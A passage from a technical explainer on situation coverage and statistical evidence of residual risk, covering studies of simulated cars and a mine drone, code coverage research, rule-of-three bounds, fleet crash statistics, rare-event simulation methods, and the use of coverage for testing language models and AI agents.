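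The choice of cells probably mattered too, because coverage seems to have helped most when an attribute was related to the fault. Guided runs revealed each of two overtaking faults more often than random runs did, by 16 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 points for the other five faults. Hawkins and Alexander think this is because a car on a long journey is more likely to overtake, and the guided method had to include long journeys to fill its cells. Another fault shifted the points the car steers towards slightly to the northeast, which has little to do with any of the three distances.

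They expect situation coverage to be more useful for mature, complex systems, whose remaining faults are harder to trigger. That is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

### Subtler faults did not change the result

Tahir and Alexander seeded three faults in the camera-based braking of their simulated car at a T-junction. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that these faults were also too easy, so they repeated the experiment with milder versions. The table shows the settings and how many extra failures the original faults caused in 100 runs. Without a seeded fault, each method produced 30 failures.

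| Setting | Normal | Original fault | Extra failures, random | Extra failures, guided | Milder fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed to accept a detected car | 0.70 | 0.95 | 39 | 28 | 0.80 |
| Part of the image in which a car counts as a hazard | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 24 | 21 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Distance at which a car counts as a hazard | 2.5 m | 1 m | 10 | 7 | 1.5 m |

Random testing produced more failures than guided testing with all three original faults, although Tahir and Alexander describe the results as similar. Even the largest gap, 69 failures against 58 in total, could be due to chance. Proma and Alexander expected guided testing to do better with subtler faults, but random testing did better again.

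Background failures were a problem here too. With the milder distance fault, the guided tests produced only 27 failures, fewer than with no fault. Proma and Alexander suggest that the car's simple software and single camera might explain this. Chance could also explain it, since the number of failures in 100 runs typically varies by four or five for a car that fails 30 percent of the time. Random testing also produced many more failures than guided testing in one of three sets of runs without a seeded fault.

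The two methods may also have been too similar for the comparison to show a difference. The guided method balances the bins of each attribute separately. Random selection does roughly the same if it picks every bin with equal probability, and 100 such runs would cover about 94 percent of the pairs of environmental conditions. That would leave the guided method little room to do better. A comparison with recorded driving, in which snow and fog are rare, would probably favour guided tests more.

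### Aiming at risky situations

One recent experiment found a very large difference. Proma (2026), in *Targeting the Right Situations*, made five mutants of the flight controller for the mine drone in the SCALOFT simulation. Fuzzy logic, which works with gradual categories such as "dark" or "narrow", turned expert rules into a risk score for each situation. The guided method ran only situations with a score above 0.7, while the random method drew from the whole domain. Each method ran ten tests on each mutant:

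| Change to the controller | Random tests that detected it | Risk-guided tests that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Control threshold | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Stored state | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Conditional logic | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Arithmetic and stored state | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 24% | 96% |

This difference is far too large to be chance, but Proma counts the share of runs that detected a mutant. Hawkins and Alexander's main comparison used the number of different faults found, and by that measure the count is five to four.

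The result supports testing risky situations first, but it is not evidence for covering the domain evenly, because the guided tests deliberately left out every low-scoring situation. A team that tested only this way could miss faults that appear in easy conditions, such as the shuttle braking for sharp shadows on sunny days.

Proma also reports no runs of the original controller. The drone had already hit a bar in total darkness in earlier SCALOFT tests. If the original controller also fails in nine out of ten dark, narrow tunnels, the 96 percent mostly shows that those tunnels are difficult. Ten runs of the original controller in the same kinds of situation would largely settle whether it fails that often.

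### What ordinary software shows

Software engineers have studied for decades whether higher code coverage finds more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 test suites by drawing tests at random from five large Java programs. They measured each suite's code coverage and the share of mutants it killed. The rank correlation between the two was high, from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly.

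Larger test suites cover more code and kill more mutants, so suite size may explain part of the correlation between the two. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation always fell. For one program it dropped from about 0.85 to almost zero, and for another from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of code coverage predicted mutant kills no better than simple ones. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but is a poor target.

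Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which disputes this way of controlling for size. Developers write tests to exercise something in particular, the paper objects, and the suite grows as a result. They don't choose a number of tests and draw that many at random. Because size and coverage rise together, the question of which one "explains" the faults found has no clear answer.

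Chen and colleagues instead selected tests one at a time, keeping a test only if it covered new code, and compared the selected tests with the same number of random tests. Across 231 real faults, the selected tests were more likely on average to find the fault. Discarding redundant tests can therefore work, even though Hawkins and Alexander got a different result using nearly the same procedure for maps. One likely reason for the difference is that a test cannot reveal a fault in code it never runs, whereas almost any map ran most of the simulated car's driving software.

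Generating tests to reach a coverage target is riskier. Gay and colleagues generated such tests for seven safety-critical systems and compared them with random tests of the same total length. On four avionics systems, tests generated for three common kinds of code coverage found 3 to 59 percent fewer mutants than random tests when judged by the systems' outputs. On the other three systems, the generated tests found far more. In software for docking a spacecraft, for example, random tests found 2 percent of the mutants, while tests generated for the coverage that aviation standards require found 23 percent. Much of that software runs only under specific conditions that random tests rarely produce.

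The safest approach was to generate random tests first and then use coverage to choose among them. On the avionics systems, this found up to 13 percent more mutants than random tests of the same length, and on the other systems it rarely found fewer.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the correlation studies in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, using 101,123 tests written by 11 language models. When the models wrote tests for correct code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also tended to kill more mutants, with a correlation of 0.82 across models. Among suites written by the same model, the correlations were mostly below 0.2. When the code already contained a bug and the tests were supposed to find it, higher coverage no longer reliably indicated better tests. This last case is usually the relevant one for the shuttle team, which is looking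 for existing faults.

### How a fault stays hidden in a filled cell

As described earlier, a test reveals a fault only if the faulty code runs (execution), corrupts the program's state (infection) and affects something the tester can see (propagation). The chance that a test in a given cell reveals the fault is therefore

P(reveal) = P(execution) × P(infection, given execution) × P(propagation, given infection).

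Suppose the shuttle sometimes misjudges the speed of partly hidden cyclists. In the cell for a cyclist at a wet crossroads, the cyclist is partly hidden in half of the tests. When the cyclist is partly hidden, the shuttle gets the speed wrong 40 percent of the time, and a wrong speed visibly changes its braking 20 percent of the time. Each test therefore has a 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4 percent chance of revealing the fault. One test fills the cell but has a 96 percent chance of missing the fault, and the team would need 57 tests in that cell for a 90 percent chance of finding it.

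Complete code coverage at least guarantees that the code runs, but filling a cell may not guarantee that the relevant code runs. With the two overtaking faults, for example, a map can fill its cell without the car ever overtaking.

Gay and colleagues measured how much propagation matters by judging the same tests in two ways. On one flight guidance system, tests generated for coverage found every mutant when the testers checked all internal variables, but only 46 percent when they checked the outputs alone. Random tests of the same length found 96 percent with the internal variables checked and 76 percent with the outputs alone. The tests generated for coverage were short and changed few inputs, so many errors never reached an output.

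The shuttle team can reduce this problem by recording internal values. If it compared each cyclist's estimated speed with the true speed in the simulator, the chance of revealing the fault would rise from 4 to 20 percent, and 11 tests would be enough.

A coverage measure can also require more of a test before counting it. Gay and colleagues tried a stricter form of code coverage that requires each condition to affect an output. Tests generated for it found 97.5 percent of the mutants in the same flight guidance system when outputs were checked, compared with 77 percent for random tests. Similarly, a driving measure could count an encounter with a cyclist only if the vehicle and cyclist would have collided or nearly collided without a reaction.

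### Designing a decisive study

A better experiment would start with a system that rarely fails before a fault is added. Researchers would run every test on both the original system and a faulty version, with the same random seed, and count the fault as found only if the original passes and the faulty version fails. This would remove most of the background failures that affected the car studies, and it would address the main doubt about the drone study.

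The study also needs many more faults than the seven, three and five used in the studies above. If random testing finds half of the faults and guided testing finds 70 percent, researchers need roughly 90 faults for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The faults should be hard enough that random testing misses many of them within the budget, and researchers should choose them before seeing any results.

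The kind of fault matters as much as the number. Hawkins and Alexander argue for situation coverage because it can expose situations the designers never provided for, yet all the seeded faults were changes to settings or code. Real faults are often omissions. Most of the ten real faults that Gay and colleagues took from a medical infusion pump's software were cases the developers had overlooked, such as requests to start and cancel an infusion arriving at the same moment. Researchers could seed an omission in the shuttle by retraining its perception on data with no cyclists at night, or by deleting the rule that gives turning lorries extra room.

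Chen and colleagues recommend measuring effort directly, for example as running time, instead of counting tests. They also advise researchers to state their causal assumptions beforehand. Correlations can mislead. If 90 percent of test suites find a fault, the ordinary correlation between coverage and finding the fault cannot exceed about 0.58, even if the two are perfectly related. Plotting the number of different faults each method has found against the time spent would be clearer.

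The study should compare more than two methods, such as uniform random tests, ordinary driving, tests spread evenly across the domain, risk-guided tests, and tests spread evenly across only the high-risk situations. Comparing the last two would show whether spreading tests out adds anything once a team has decided to concentrate on risk. Researchers could also include a dummy grid, with cells based on attributes that should not matter, such as the colour of parked cars. If covering the dummy grid reveals as many faults as covering the real one, the real attributes are not helping to find faults.

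## Turning coverage into a claim about remaining risk

Suppose the shuttle team has fixed every fault its tests exposed. The authority must then decide whether the shuttle may carry passengers. That decision depends on the residual risk, which is the risk of harm that remains after all testing and mitigation. A coverage percentage doesn't measure this risk. If the tests have filled 99 percent of the cells, the other 1 percent might account for a thousandth of the shuttle's encounters with other road users or for half of them. The shuttle may also fail in cells the tests have filled.

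Wiesbrock defines risk as the severity of the damage multiplied by the probability of the failure. Added up over the cells, this gives

risk per encounter = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ,

where wᵢ is the exposure of cell i (its share of all encounters), pᵢ is the probability that the shuttle fails in such an encounter, and sᵢ is the average harm from a failure there.

All three factors matter. Suppose the shuttle fails in one of every 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, whether it passes them at a crawl or at nearly 30 km/h. Slow encounters make up 10 percent of the total, and one in 1,000 of their failures causes a serious injury. Fast encounters make up 1 percent, and one in ten of their failures causes a serious injury. The fast encounters therefore carry ten times the total risk of the slow ones, even though they are a tenth as common.

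The team also has to draw the tests at random from the conditions within each cell, the tests have to be independent, and the software or person checking them has to notice when the shuttle fails. Three hundred snow tests on one street on one afternoon may reveal little more than a few would.

### The untested share dominates the bound

Nobody knows the true failure probabilities, but tests can provide an upper limit uᵢ for each tested cell. For untested cells the team has no evidence, so the only safe limit is 1. If W is the total exposure of all untested conditions, then

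P(failure) ≤ Σ wᵢuᵢ + W,

where the sum runs over the tested cells and the limits hold for all of them at once.

For example, suppose the tests limit the failure probability to 1 in 10,000 for 99 percent of exposure and leave 1 percent untested. The bound is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101,

or about 1 in 100. Nearly all of it comes from the untested conditions. If the team made its limit for the tested conditions ten times stricter, the bound would fall only to 0.0100. If it instead reduced the untested share from 1 to 0.1 percent, the bound would fall to 0.0011.

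W has to include the cells the team left out and the events missing from its table. The team can estimate the probability of the missing events with the Good-Turing method.

The team needs evidence before it can assume a failure probability below 1 for untested encounters, even though the shuttle will not fail in all of them. One option is to make the shuttle stop in unfamiliar conditions. If it recognises them and stops safely 99 times in 100, the untested share contributes 0.0001 instead of 0.01, and the bound falls to about 0.0002. That success rate is hard to demonstrate. The team could leave known conditions, such as snow, out of the training data and test whether the shuttle stops in them, but the shuttle might still fail to stop in conditions nobody has thought of.

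### The rule of three

The upper limit for a tested condition usually comes from a simple calculation. If the shuttle fails with probability p in each test, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure per test is about 3/n. The limit is 0.01 after 300 tests without a failure and 0.0001 after 30,000. At one minute per simulated test, running 30,000 tests one after another takes about three weeks.

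The 95 percent means that a shuttle that fails more often than the limit would pass all n tests less than 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the shuttle is safe, which would also depend on what people knew about the shuttle before the tests.

The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failed test and 6.3/n with two. If the team fixes the fault, it can't drop the failed test and claim 3/n from the rest, because the repaired software is a different system.

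Three times the inverse of the target is also the bare minimum number of tests. Suppose the target is 1 failure in 10,000 and the shuttle actually fails once in 20,000 encounters. Although it is twice as good as it needs to be, it has only a 22 percent chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. For a campaign that tolerates some failures, Wiesbrock gives the sample size

n ≥ (z₁ × √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²,

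where p₀ is the target, p is the failure rate the team expects, and z₁ and z₂ set the chances of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. If both chances are 5 percent, z₁ and z₂ are 1.645, and the team needs about 315,000 tests.

### Three limits from the same 4,800 tests

The same results can support very different limits. Road surface and light together form 16 cells. Suppose, unrealistically, that all 16 are equally likely, and that the shuttle passes 300 tests in each:

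| What the claim is about | Calculation | 95% limit on failure |
|---|---|---|
| The average encounter | 3 / 4,800 | 0.0006 |
| One cell, chosen beforehand | 3 / 300 | 0.01 |
| Every cell at once | −ln(0.05/16) / 300 | 0.019 |

The last limit is the loosest because each cell adds another chance of error. If the team calculated 16 separate 95 percent limits, the probability that at least one was too low could be as high as 56 percent. Dividing the 5 percent chance of error allowed for each limit by 16 keeps that probability at 5 percent or less.

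The pooled limit of 0.0006 supports a claim about the average encounter if the tests follow the exposure distribution. But it allows the shuttle to fail once in 100 encounters on ice at night if it never fails elsewhere, because 0.01/16 is about 0.0006. If a hard winter doubles the exposure of that cell, the average failure rate doubles too.

The limit of 0.01 is appropriate for a single cell chosen before anyone has seen the results, for instance because the operator wants to add a night service on icy roads. The limit of 0.019 is appropriate for a claim that no cell is worse than a stated level, or when the exposure may change or the assessor picks a cell after looking at the results.

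Real cells are not equally likely. If all tests pass, a limit on the average failure probability is

3 × the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of tests in cell i. The probability that every test passes is about e^(−Σnᵢpᵢ). If the average failure probability were above this limit, Σnᵢpᵢ would be above 3, and the shuttle would pass every test less than 5 percent of the time. Suppose dry roads in daylight account for 40 percent of encounters but get only 300 of the 4,800 tests. The limit is then 3 × 0.4/300 = 0.004, more than six times the pooled figure. A balanced test set is therefore an inefficient way to support a claim about the average.

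### Where testing runs out

For the most demanding targets, the rule of three requires an impossible number of tests. Civil aircraft, for example, must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. This limit is reasonable because even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of at least one such failure at about 10 percent for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

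They then consider an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that the system runs another t hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), so after 1,000 failure-free hours there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of another billion.

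The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Seeing a single failure would therefore take over a million years of testing with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000.

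Fixing faults along the way doesn't solve this. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini report that after 40 failures of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for another program and calculated that the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years to appear.

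Supporting evidence, such as a good development process or mathematical proofs, allows stronger claims, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it still fell far short of the most demanding targets. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

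How much reliability a team can show depends on the system and the evidence it can collect. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to readers who credited them with a general limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The shuttle team can reasonably hope to show fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, but it can't show by testing alone that the shuttle will kill fewer people than human drivers do.

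### What fleets have driven since

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the best-known calculation for road vehicles. Human drivers in the United States have a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, an automated fleet would need to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet that really is 20 percent safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing it. Because injuries are much more common than deaths, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

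At least one company has now driven distances that looked out of reach in 2016. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its previously reported pace of over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed the 275 million mile threshold in early July. But that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's published category combines deaths with serious injuries. The percentages imply about three crashes in that category, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

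This is strong evidence about the average mile. The figures for single cities are weaker, because each city is like a cell with fewer tests. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in three of its five cities, so the rule of three applies directly:

| City | Miles driven | Human rate per million miles | 95% limit for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
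| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in all three cities. In Atlanta, however, average human drivers would have had a 15 percent chance of covering the same distance without such a crash.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Nobody can repeat this comparison for Waymo's competitors, because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*).

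Even a very large fleet leaves part of the domain untested. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own figures nor the human benchmark covers snow. The benchmark also excludes freeways and makes no adjustment for time of day. In the bound above, all 271 million miles would reduce the first term but leave snow in W. Waymo uses a safety case before each release to claim that its vehicles are safe enough, and treats the crash data as a later check rather than as proof.

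Experts disagree about how much the 2016 calculation still matters. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) calls it dated. He argues that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier miles, that the human crash rate is hard to pin down, and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering one. He adds that a good average can hide a shift of risk onto particular people. Ladkin (2025) replies that neither the questions nor the arithmetic is dated. The two positions are compatible, since the arithmetic still gives the minimum distance and Koopman's objections are reasons why that distance may not be enough.

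### Getting more from fewer tests

Several methods reduce the number of tests needed to support a claim about remaining risk. Each replaces some testing with an assumption, so the claim is only as reliable as that assumption.

In importance sampling, each failure counts as w(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where q(x) is the probability of choosing test x and w(x) is its probability in operation. Suppose the shuttle fails in 1 percent of encounters on snow and nowhere else, and snow makes up 1 percent of encounters, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. To estimate this rate with a standard error of 20 percent, the team needs about 25 failures. That takes 250,000 tests if encounters are drawn in the proportions seen in operation, but 2,500 if all the tests are on snow.

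The method assumes that the team knows the exposure and samples everywhere the system might fail. If the shuttle also fails once in 10,000 dry encounters, tests on snow alone miss half of the risk.

Feng and colleagues used this approach in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the simulated vehicles around the tested car to make dangerous manoeuvres at safety-critical moments, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. The weights they apply to the results depend on a model of how people normally drive. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated crash rate will be wrong however many tests the team runs.

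Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. Höhndorf and colleagues applied it to verifying AI within an ODD in 2024. For collisions between the shuttle and a cyclist, it could work like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 encounters in realistic proportions and find the gap that the closest 10 percent fall below, say 3 metres.
2. Make small random changes to those 100 encounters, keeping only variants with a gap below 3 metres, until there are 1,000 again. A statistical rule keeps the variants in realistic proportions.
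3. Find the gap that the closest 10 percent of these fall below, say 1.8 metres, and repeat until enough encounters end in a collision.

If a tenth of the encounters qualify at each of six levels, the probability of a collision is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The team needs about 5,500 simulations to estimate this, whereas a million ordinary simulations would produce only one collision on average.

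Subset simulation assumes that the gap shrinks gradually on the way to a collision. If the shuttle keeps a generous distance from every cyclist except one in a reflective cape, whom it doesn't detect, there are no narrowing gaps to guide the search to that failure. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that software tends to fail under specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under steadily increasing stress. Subset simulation is therefore better suited to testing braking and steering than recognition.

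Conservative Bayesian inference uses what engineers believed before the tests, but makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything they did not state. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that expert judgement will always play a part because safety claims are rarely certain. Suppose an expert is 99 percent confident that the shuttle fails in at most 1 in 100,000 encounters. The worst case for the remaining 1 percent is that the shuttle always fails. The probability of failure in the next encounter is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 1 in 100. Almost all of that probability comes from the expert's 1 percent doubt, just as a small untested share of the domain can account for most of the estimated risk when the rest has been tested thoroughly.

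Tests without failures can quickly reduce that doubt. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most ε. After n passed tests, the confidence that it is at most p is no lower than

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

If engineers start out 90 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, they need 755 failure-free tests to be 95 percent confident that it is at most 1 in 1,000, compared with 2,995 under the rule of three. If they start out only 50 percent confident, they need 2,973, so a weak prior belief barely reduces the number of tests. These results depend on the prior confidence being justified. An assessor should ask what evidence supports the 90 percent and whether the team wrote it down before testing.

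Cell-wise reliability models estimate the failure rate directly by multiplying exposure by failure probability in each of many very small cells and adding the results. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues make each cell small enough that all its inputs have the same correct label. The label on one photograph of a cyclist can then be used for thousands of slightly altered copies, and the share that the classifier gets wrong is the estimated failure probability for that cell.

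This saves much of the labelling, but it assumes that the copies vary in the same ways as real images. Adding noise to a photograph taken in sunshine does not show how the classifier performs in fog. The total is also an estimate, not an upper limit. If the team treats errors in different cells as independent when one hidden fault affects many of them, it will understate the uncertainty.

### When the simulator is wrong

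Most of these methods need a simulator. Littlewood and Strigini note in their 2011 article that cheap computing has made very long test campaigns feasible, but that confidence then depends more on how trustworthy the test equipment and the check for failures are.

The effect is easy to calculate. A real encounter can end in failure either because the simulator would have predicted it or because the simulator would have wrongly predicted a pass. So

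P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulator passes but reality fails).

Suppose the shuttle passes a million simulated tests, which limits the first term to 0.000003. The team then repeats 300 of them on a track and finds no case in which the simulator was too optimistic, which limits the second term to 0.01. The two limits add up to 0.010003. If the shuttle passed all 300 track tests, the team could have claimed a limit of 0.01 without any simulation.

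To benefit from the million tests, the team has to assume more about the simulator's errors. It could compare real and simulated stopping distances instead of pass/fail results. If the distances differ by 10 centimetres on average and the errors follow a normal distribution, an error of more than half a metre will be very rare, and the team can count any simulated test that leaves a gap of less than half a metre to the obstacle as a failure. This argument is reasonable for brakes, whose physics engineers understand well, but much weaker for a camera's response to snow.

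The check for failures needs the same scrutiny. If it misses one failure in five, the team's limit has to rise by a quarter, because the real failure rate is 1/0.8, or 1.25, times the rate it detects. The team can measure the share it misses by inserting known failures into the recordings and counting how many the check finds.

### After a software update

Strictly speaking, the test count restarts from zero with every software update. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and updates its software weekly, a week without a serious injury gives an upper limit of 0.75 serious injuries per million miles. The human rate in Waymo's cities is 0.21, so no single version would run long enough to show that its rate was lower than that of human drivers.

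Developers therefore need a reason to carry old evidence over. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance that a method succeeds next time if it has succeeded in all n attempts so far and nothing else is known: (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the shuttle team has made 50 updates without making the shuttle less safe, the chance that the next update makes it less safe is still 1/52, or about 2 percent. Littlewood and Strigini also note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do.

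The team can do better by comparing the two versions directly. The new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if it behaves differently there, so

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(new version behaves differently and fails).

Suppose the team replays a large representative set of encounters and finds that the new version behaves differently in 2 percent of them. The new version then passes all 600 tests drawn at random from that 2 percent. The limit on the added risk is 0.02 × 3/600 = 0.0001. Reaching the same limit by testing across the whole domain would have taken 30,000 tests. This method works well for a small change to the braking logic, but a retrained perception network may respond a little differently to every image, and the team may have to start testing again.

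Changes in the surroundings can invalidate old evidence even if the software stays the same. A new school on the route changes the exposure, and a new type of electric scooter increases the untested share.

### What an assessor should ask

An assessor should begin with the untested share, because good results elsewhere cannot compensate for it. The main questions are:

- What share of operation has the team not tested, including the cells it excluded and events it has never seen? What failure rate did it assume there, and why?
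- Where do the exposure figures come from, and how much does the bound change if snow or darkness is twice as common?
- Does the claim concern the average encounter, one condition or every condition, and did the team use the matching limit?
- Did the team fix the number of tests and the pass criteria beforehand, and did it report every failure, including those it later repaired?
- From how many separate days, places and drives do the tests in each cell come?
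- How many deliberately inserted failures did the checking software miss?
- Which results exist only in simulation, and in which conditions did the team compare the simulator with reality?
- Which software version did each test use, and what justifies applying the result to the current one?
- If the team used a method that needs fewer tests, what does it assume, and how large would the bound be without that assumption?
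- How did the team get from a failure rate to a rate of injuries, and does that step also hold for children, cyclists and wheelchair users?
- What will the operator measure after release, and what result would make it stop the service?

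## Applying coverage to language models and AI agents

The shuttle's makers can list the conditions in which it works and have it stop in any others. A general chatbot has no comparable limits, because people can type anything into it. AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a payment system, also act on what they read. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones by the range of tasks they support. Coverage is much easier to measure for domain-specific agents.

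This section's example of a domain-specific agent is an invented assistant that handles car insurance claims. It has six tools, which let it look up a policy, request a document, read a document, estimate the damage, approve a payment of up to €1,000, or refer the claim to a person. Its makers describe incoming messages with five attributes: type of request (six values), language (four), kind of sender (four), state of the paperwork (three) and writing style (three). That gives 6 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 864 cells and 157 pairs of values, far fewer than the shuttle has.

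### Grids of tasks, languages and users

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), made an early attempt at such a grid for language models in general. They described each use as a combination of task, subject area and language, such as summarising news in English. They chose 16 core uses and seven properties, including accuracy, fairness and toxicity, and measured 98 of the 112 combinations (87.5 percent). Earlier tests had covered an average of 17.9 percent of the core uses per model. HELM raised this to 96 percent for 30 models.

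The denominator of the 87.5 percent contains only 16 chosen uses, all in English, so the figure is not a share of everything people do with language models. Liang and colleagues selected the uses from a larger taxonomy so that readers could see what was missing, and they listed the gaps they thought most urgent.

A benchmark's name is often the only guide to what it covers. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (*BenchBrowser*, 2026) point out that a "poetry" benchmark may never test haikus. Their tool searches more than 20 benchmark collections for questions relevant to a use that someone describes in ordinary language. An insurer could use it to check whether any benchmark there includes disputes over repair costs. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that the mix of subjects also differs between a benchmark's language versions, so a lower score in Korean than in English may partly reflect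 different subjects.

### Combinations of prompt features

Engineers can also divide a prompt into features and combine them. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) does this for in-car assistants that recommend places to visit, including one from BMW. A language model turns a combination such as "Italian restaurant, rated at least 4, polite, no typos" into a request. Rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a type of food for a car repair shop. The 13 features still have 11,664,000 combinations. At five seconds per test, running each once would take about 675 days.

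STELLAR searches for failures instead of covering the grid. It keeps the combinations that produced the worst responses, mixes and alters them, and tests the new combinations. Across these assistants and a set of safety tests, it found on average 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods, including random testing and a method based on a coverage grid. As with searches for crashes, the share of tests that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in normal use.

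Pairwise testing requires fewer tests. For the claims assistant, a pairwise array needs at least 24, one for each combination of request type and language. But Wan and Wang's pairwise arrays missed nearly half of the vulnerable questions about photographs. Testing only the strongest version of every change also missed failures. Two Qwen models failed under some weaker combination on 11 to 14 percent of the questions for which they had passed all 25 of the strongest combinations. A model that passes with a badly blurred photograph and many typos may therefore still fail with slight blur and a few typos.

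### One cell, many wordings

One cell for the claims assistant is "new claim, in English, from the policyholder, with a document missing and many typos". Thousands of different messages fit that description, and the uniformity hypothesis would have to hold for all of them.

Results from language models cast doubt on this assumption. In HELM, one large model answered 72.6 percent of questions about stories correctly. The figure fell to 38.9 percent when the model also had to answer correctly after changes such as added typos. Setting up the prompt differently could move a model's accuracy on a single task from 30 to 80 percent.

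Those models date from 2022, and newer ones fail less often, but their failures can still depend on small details. Wan and Wang had two people check 300 of their altered questions, and all 300 kept their meaning and remained readable. About 90 percent of the two Qwen models' failures recurred when rerun, so most came from the particular combination of image and wording rather than from chance. Repeating one message many times would not reveal these failures, so a team also needs many differently worded messages in each cell.

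Testing a language model or agent also requires repeated runs, because the same message can produce different responses. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. If the target is an 85 percent success rate, an agent that succeeds in 90 of 100 runs gets an inconclusive verdict, because its true rate could plausibly be as low as 83 percent. An agent that succeeds in 180 of 200 runs just passes.

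### Comparing tests with real use

A team with records of real conversations can check whether its tests resemble them. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared benchmarks with real questions about climate change by topic, purpose and the form of answer people wanted. The benchmarks concentrated on science and looking up facts, while users more often wanted practical knowledge and structured explanations. The topics in the latest Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report closely matched those of users' questions, so existing documents can be a reasonable source of attributes when there is no written domain description.

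With embeddings, the insurer could find real messages that have no test nearby, without having to list topics first. For images and sound, the choice of encoder can change coverage greatly. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) found that coverage of text was stable across seven encoders, although scores for realism and diversity varied more. All seven are general-purpose text encoders, so they may share weaknesses. If they all place "I hit a parked car" close to "someone hit my parked car", the insurer will not notice when one of the two is missing from the tests.

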